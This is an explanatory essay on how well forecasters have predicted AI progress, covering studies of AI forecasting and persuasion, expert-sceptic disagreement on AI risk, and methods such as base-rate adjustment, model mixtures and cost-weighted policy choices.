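Narayanan and Kapoor rarely make predictions that could soon be proved wrong, but they made two about AI's capabilities. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They chose these tasks because they think there are few tasks in which AI can far surpass people as it did in chess.

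Metaculus has tested the first prediction by entering teams of AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters in the same tournaments. If both teams give a probability to something that then happens, the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bot team and the professional team did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, the score they would get if they always gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a score of −1.25 for early 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26. The professionals were still slightly ahead, but a gap that small could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

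A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raised another objection in *Not So Fast*. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so the newer systems may also be repeating human traders' forecasts.

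Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, since AI has matched trained people but not clearly passed them. But AI's improvement should worry anyone relying on that prediction. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgement from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since worked with a company that builds AI forecasters. The next year or two should be more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* explains that AI may level off near the human standard because world events are only so predictable, or it may keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to level off, because they think trained teams with simple tools are already nearly as accurate as possible.

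Their second prediction has held up less well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade strangers in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, they moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Of 275 individual human persuaders, none was reliably better than AI.

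The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The extra training did not significantly improve their results. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters did, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

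Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the exact prediction, because neither changing your mind about a policy nor giving to charity is clearly against your own interest. All the conversations were also in writing, which is not how canvassers usually work. But the prediction rested on the idea that human limitations matter little in persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that one of them, slow typing, matters a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that fast computation gives no decisive advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess, but it apparently gives one in written argument.

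### Why were the slow forecasts wrong?

The slow forecasts could have missed for at least three reasons. The outside view may not work for AI, the forecasters may have compared AI with the wrong past cases, or they may have known too little about AI.

Methods based on the past have done fairly well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend on each question, or one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change formula did well because so many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but it would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. In the survey about 2025, the respondents who did well mostly extended recent trends, and some of those who underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test had not looked at its trend.

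The choice of past cases explains more. Superforecasters built their skill on political and economic questions, where usually nothing dramatic happens. In the Metaculus tournament of early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". In the standard instructions for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for predicting whether a government will fall this year, but the natural comparison for a new AI benchmark is with earlier AI benchmarks, on which scores have usually climbed fast.

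Forecasters who were too cautious about AI were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. The experts were even less accurate on both questions. Expecting faster progress in every technology because AI had advanced faster than forecast would have made these errors larger. Hydrogen plants and carbon capture depend on building large equipment, so they may be a better guide to AI's physical effects than to its test scores.

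In 2022, experts gave the AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, so lack of knowledge was part of the problem. But the researchers who forecast a famous mathematical proof for 2054 were specialists. Todd also knew the field well, and he attributes his early errors to two misjudgements. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he was unsure whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect a benchmark score that had just doubled from 2% to 4% to reach about 6% next, when another doubling would take it to 8%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes.

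Alexander reports that some experts deny there is anything to explain. Forecasters can use a sound method and still miss many questions at once if the questions are correlated, meaning that the same event affects them all. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four was

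0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' probabilities would imply about 1 in 500. Seeing all four happen would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

But better language models raise scores on every such test. If the olympiad gold could happen only when the other three results also happened, the chance of all four would be the chance of the gold alone, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The four results together would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1, no more than the gold would alone.

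Forecasters expected AI progress to be slower than it was in 2021, 2022, 2025 and the summer of 2026. Each later group could see how the earlier ones had gone wrong, so correlation is a weaker excuse for the repeated error. The repetition is good evidence that skilled forecasters' usual habits lead them to underrate AI capability a year or a few years ahead. It is much weaker evidence about the economy in 2040, because one long run of fast progress in AI models could explain every miss.

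### Why sceptics and worried experts stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better arguments could bring the two sides together before the outcomes were known. It used an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the findings in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, followed by a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025).

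According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group, who were all experts on the subject, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other after many hours of reading and discussion.

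The participants mostly understood each other's arguments, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also didn't disagree much about anything they could check by 2030. They looked for the questions whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

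Most of the disagreement was about the decades after 2030, and for many of the sceptics it was largely about speed. The sceptics expected change to be slow and were reluctant to trust long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result.

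The forecasting record since then has not settled the question for them either. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about the long-term risks as those who did badly.

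## How much weight should each kind of evidence get?

Test results and knowledge of how AI improves deserve most of the weight in forecasting what AI will be able to do, while the history of earlier technologies deserves most of the weight in forecasting how fast AI will spread. A combined forecast should also state how likely AI is to shorten the delays that slowed those technologies. That probability is the hardest number to estimate and has the largest effect on the estimated chance of a transformation in the next fifteen years.

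### Adjusting the average for the case at hand

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a rule for how far a forecaster should move away from a base rate. They imagine a publisher predicting the sales of a new book. Books of its type sell 4,000 copies on average, but this one is impressive and the publisher expects it to sell 12,000. Publishers' impressions are only partly reliable, so the best forecast lies somewhere between the two figures:

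forecast = class average + predictability × (specific estimate − class average)

Predictability is the correlation between such predictions and what happened, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. A publisher without records can estimate it roughly by judging how often they could pick which of two books would sell more, then doubling that share and subtracting one. A publisher who would be right 80% of the time has a predictability of 0.6 and should forecast 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

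The same rule can combine the two views of AI. Suppose that earlier technologies took an average of 30 years to transform the economy, and that AI would take 3 years according to a detailed forecast.

| Predictability | Pairs of cases ranked correctly | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 years |
| 0.3 | 65% | About 22 years |
| 0.8 | 90% | About 8 years |
| 1 | 100% | 3 years |

To justify 0.8, forecasters would have to correctly pick which of two new technologies would transform the economy sooner nine times out of ten. Nobody has shown that forecasters can do this. The students in Buehler's thesis study achieved a correlation of almost 0.8, but they were predicting their own work a few weeks ahead. For forecasts of economic change decades ahead, 0.3 is easier to defend. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that hindsight makes people overestimate how predictable events were.

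The result also depends on the scale. Moving 30% of the way from 30 years to 3 gives about 22 years if we measure the distance in years. If we measure it proportionally, 3 is a tenth of 30, so the result is 30 × 0.1^0.3, or about 15 years. A proportional scale may suit technologies better, since their average adoption lags have ranged from 7 to 120 years.

Low predictability should also leave the forecast very uncertain. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is √(1 − predictability²) times as wide as the range for its class. It is 95% as wide when predictability is 0.3 and 60% as wide when predictability is 0.8. A forecaster who arrives at "about 22 years" should therefore give a range nearly as wide as the one in the historical record.

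Kahneman and Tversky had not tested their procedure systematically, and they expected the objection that it would hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that fallible forecasters can correctly predict a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it is less reassuring about AI, a single case in which missing an exceptional outcome could do far more harm than a false alarm.

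### Keeping both outcomes in a mixture

The correction gives a single date, but the evidence about AI may point to two very different ones. A mixture of models keeps both. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast model and a slow one, with these illustrative probabilities for when AI transforms the economy:

| | Within 5 years | 5 to 20 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 80% | 14% | 6% |
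| Slow model | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Equal mixture | 41% | 16% | 43% |

If the fast model's best estimate is 3 years and the slow model's is 30, the average is 16.5 years. A government that planned for the average would be planning for the least likely of the three timelines.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, recommended combining models in the 2013 post *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The forecaster weights several reference classes by their relevance, then adjusts the result for anything important they miss. In Muehlhauser's example, someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city can combine outside views such as online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. But if they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they should overrule all of these. Muehlhauser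 also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" implies that one reference class should be favored, which may not be justified.

The adjustment is the risky step, as it was for the experts who assumed that solar power would stop getting cheaper. But Muehlhauser gives a case where an adjustment would have helped. The speed of individual computer processors had risen for decades, through several changes of hardware, so the outside view was that it would keep rising. Engineers could see that heat and power use would become unmanageable around 2005, and the trend broke in 2004. A researcher who later looked into this history reported in a comment that the industry had warned of these obstacles well in advance in its technical roadmaps and had timed them accurately. Yet the roadmaps' targets for processor speed took little account of the obstacles and stayed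 far too high until the 2007 edition.

### Updating the weights

Forecasters should update the weights in a mixture of models as events test the models. They multiply each model's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the fast model starts with a weight of 30% and the slow one with 70%. An AI system then reaches a test score that had a 60% chance under the fast model and a 20% chance under the slow one. The products are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the fast model's weight rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%.

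This calculation can mislead if each model makes claims about both capability and diffusion. The test score is evidence about capability, but the update also raises the forecaster's trust in whatever the fast model predicts about hospitals and factories. It is better to give each combination of claims its own weight, as in this illustration:

| Capability | Diffusion | Weight before | Chance given to the score | Weight after |
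|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Quick | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Fast | Slow | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Slow | Quick | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Slow | Slow | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The total weight on fast capability rises from 50% to 75%, but the weight on quick diffusion rises only from 30% to 35%. The weight on quick diffusion rises only because this forecaster already thought it was more likely if capability advanced fast.

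The record so far supports this separation. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was accurate about how AI systems would develop but much less accurate about how society would react. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions, such as next year's test scores, may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones.

There is also a statistical reason to separate the claims. The usual way of updating a mixture assumes that exactly one of the models is right. Another comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues, who found that this assumption made the method less accurate in practice than cruder ones, and that it did better when it could consider combinations of models. If AI improves as fast as *AI 2027* predicts but spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, each account is only half right. After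 a long series of test results, a forecaster who can choose only between the two complete accounts would put nearly all the weight on *AI 2027*, including its claims about robot factories.

### A forecast in stages

A forecaster can also use different evidence for each stage. The example below uses illustrative numbers to estimate when AI will change the economy as much as electricity changed American factories by the 1920s.

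Trends in test results, and evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development, are the best guide to what AI will be able to do. Suppose they suggest that AI will first be able to do nearly all computer-based work in 2028 (40% chance), 2033 (30%) or 2043 (30%). History is the best guide to how fast technologies spread. Suppose it implies a 25-year delay between AI gaining this ability and its widespread use. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that AI this capable would cut the delay to 5 years, for instance by redesigning firms' work and helping to install itself.

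| AI becomes capable | Delay | Economy transformed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 years | 2033 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| 2033 | 5 years | 2038 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |
| 2043 | 5 years | 2048 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |
| 2028 | 25 years | 2053 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| 2033 | 25 years | 2058 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% |
| 2043 | 25 years | 2068 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% |

The chance of a transformation is 28% by 2040 and 64% by 2053, and the average date is 2051. A serious forecast would fill the gaps between these years by using continuous ranges instead of three dates and two delays.

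Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Input | Range tried | Chance by 2040 | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI shortens the delay | 20% to 60% | 14% to 42% | 2055 to 2047 |
| Chance that AI is capable by 2033 | 50% to 90% | 20% to 36% | 2054 to 2048 |
| Length of the historical delay | 35 to 15 years | 28% throughout | 2057 to 2045 |

Whether the economy changes by 2040 depends most on the chance that AI shortens the delay. The length of the historical delay has the largest effect on the average date, but it doesn't affect the chance of change by 2040, because even a 15-year delay would be too long. The argument over whether electricity took 25 or 35 years therefore matters little to someone worried about the 2030s.

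The example assumes that AI is equally likely to shorten the delay no matter when it becomes capable. That may be wrong, because a very early date would probably mean that AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon be even more capable. If the chance of a shorter delay is 60% for the 2028 date, 40% for 2033 and 20% for 2043, the overall chance of a shorter delay hardly changes, but the chance of a transformation by 2040 rises from 28% to 36%.

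It also starts the whole delay from the date when AI becomes fully capable. Diffusion has already begun with weaker systems, and some firms will have done part of their reorganising by 2028. A forecaster should subtract that progress from the delay, or the predicted date will be too late.

People disagree widely about the chance that AI shortens the delay. The AI Futures Project rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Someone who put the chance of a shorter delay at 5% would get only a 3.5% chance of a transformation by 2040, even with the same optimistic dates for capability. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the question gradually, since today's fast uptake and small economic effects fit both sides' expectations. Forecasters may have to wait to see how systems that are much more capable cope with the usual obstacles.

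### Counting the same evidence twice

All these methods go wrong if a forecaster treats related evidence as independent, as the four AI results from the 2022 tournament showed. Three independent test results like the one in the first updating example would raise the fast model's weight from 30% to 92%, but if one better language model produced all three scores, the weight should stay close to 56%.

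Forecasts overlap in the same way. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half. People who forecast AI often know each other, read the same reports and start from the same METR data, so a high correlation is plausible. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about investment. The companies that spend the most on AI are often the ones that predict the fastest progress, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts.

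Surveying more people also doesn't correct a mistake they share. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial of early-2025 coding tools, now out of date, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Surveying a thousand such developers instead of fifty would not have made the result more accurate.

Forecasters can also count past delays twice. Some detailed forecasts already allow for the usual delays, so moving them towards the historical average gives a date that is too late.

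### If AI has no precedent

Some people object that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for any reference class to be usable. Kahneman and Tversky accepted in 1977 that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They said that an expert with few or no relevant past cases has to rely on the details of the problem.

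*Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes two opposite responses to this difficulty. Yudkowsky recommends a "weak inside view" for anything really new, in which the forecaster thinks through the causes but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favours one side. Hanson replies that new theories are far too easy to invent. When we know little about a subject, he would rather rely on ideas that have already proved useful on familiar subjects.

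Yudkowsky complains that people who use growth modes claim to know too much when they predict how fast the economy will double after the next jump. The same complaint applies to a detailed forecast that gives the month in which AI will automate research. The weak inside view he recommends might support "AI research will probably speed up a lot", but not a date.

When a case seems to have no reference class, Kahneman and Tversky suggest predicting a different quantity for which one can be found. For example, percentage budget overruns are easier to compare across unrelated products than development costs are, because overruns depend on how realistic the planners were. For AI, a forecaster could look at how late the developers' own predictions have been. By Todd's figures, what company leaders predicted usually took one to three times as long as they had said, so an estimate of 3 years would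 become 3 to 9 years. This is far less than the 30 years in the first example, but most of Todd's cases concerned what AI could do, so they are weak evidence of how long hospitals and factories will take to change.

Splitting the forecast into stages weakens the objection further. AI as a whole may have no precedent, but licensing a medicine, retraining staff and building a factory have many. The objection remains strong for the chance that AI shortens the delays, because no earlier technology could plan its own installation. Forecasters have to judge that chance from the details, and they should state their estimate so that others can see how much of the result depends on it.

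### When one mistake costs more than the other

Planners should sometimes prepare for an outcome that isn't the most probable one. Williams argues that none of the arguments against expecting superintelligence soon is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that it may arrive soon. Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

The reasoning is the same as for insurance. Most houses never burn down, but owners insure them because a fire would cost so much more than the premium. For AI, suppose a government has three options, with these illustrative costs:

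| Policy | Cost if change is fast | Cost if change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Build the capacity to test AI and respond to emergencies | 40 | 2 |
| Impose drastic restrictions on AI | 20 | 40 |

If the chance of fast change is 20%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6 for building capacity and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36 for drastic restrictions. Building capacity is the best choice even though fast change is unlikely. With these losses, it remains best at any probability between about 3% and 66%, so a sceptic who puts the chance at 10% should support the same policy as a believer who puts it at 60%.

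The third option shows the limits of the argument from unequal costs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, hinder the defensive use of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They also point out that, taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any spending on precautions, because someone can always name a possible catastrophe. The argument depends on good estimates of what each policy would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

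The stages also matter for policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to capability and labour policy to economic effects. They want security measures to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing capacity too early is a fairly minor mistake. They also note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so even a government that expects slow change would have to start on them before the jobs disappear.
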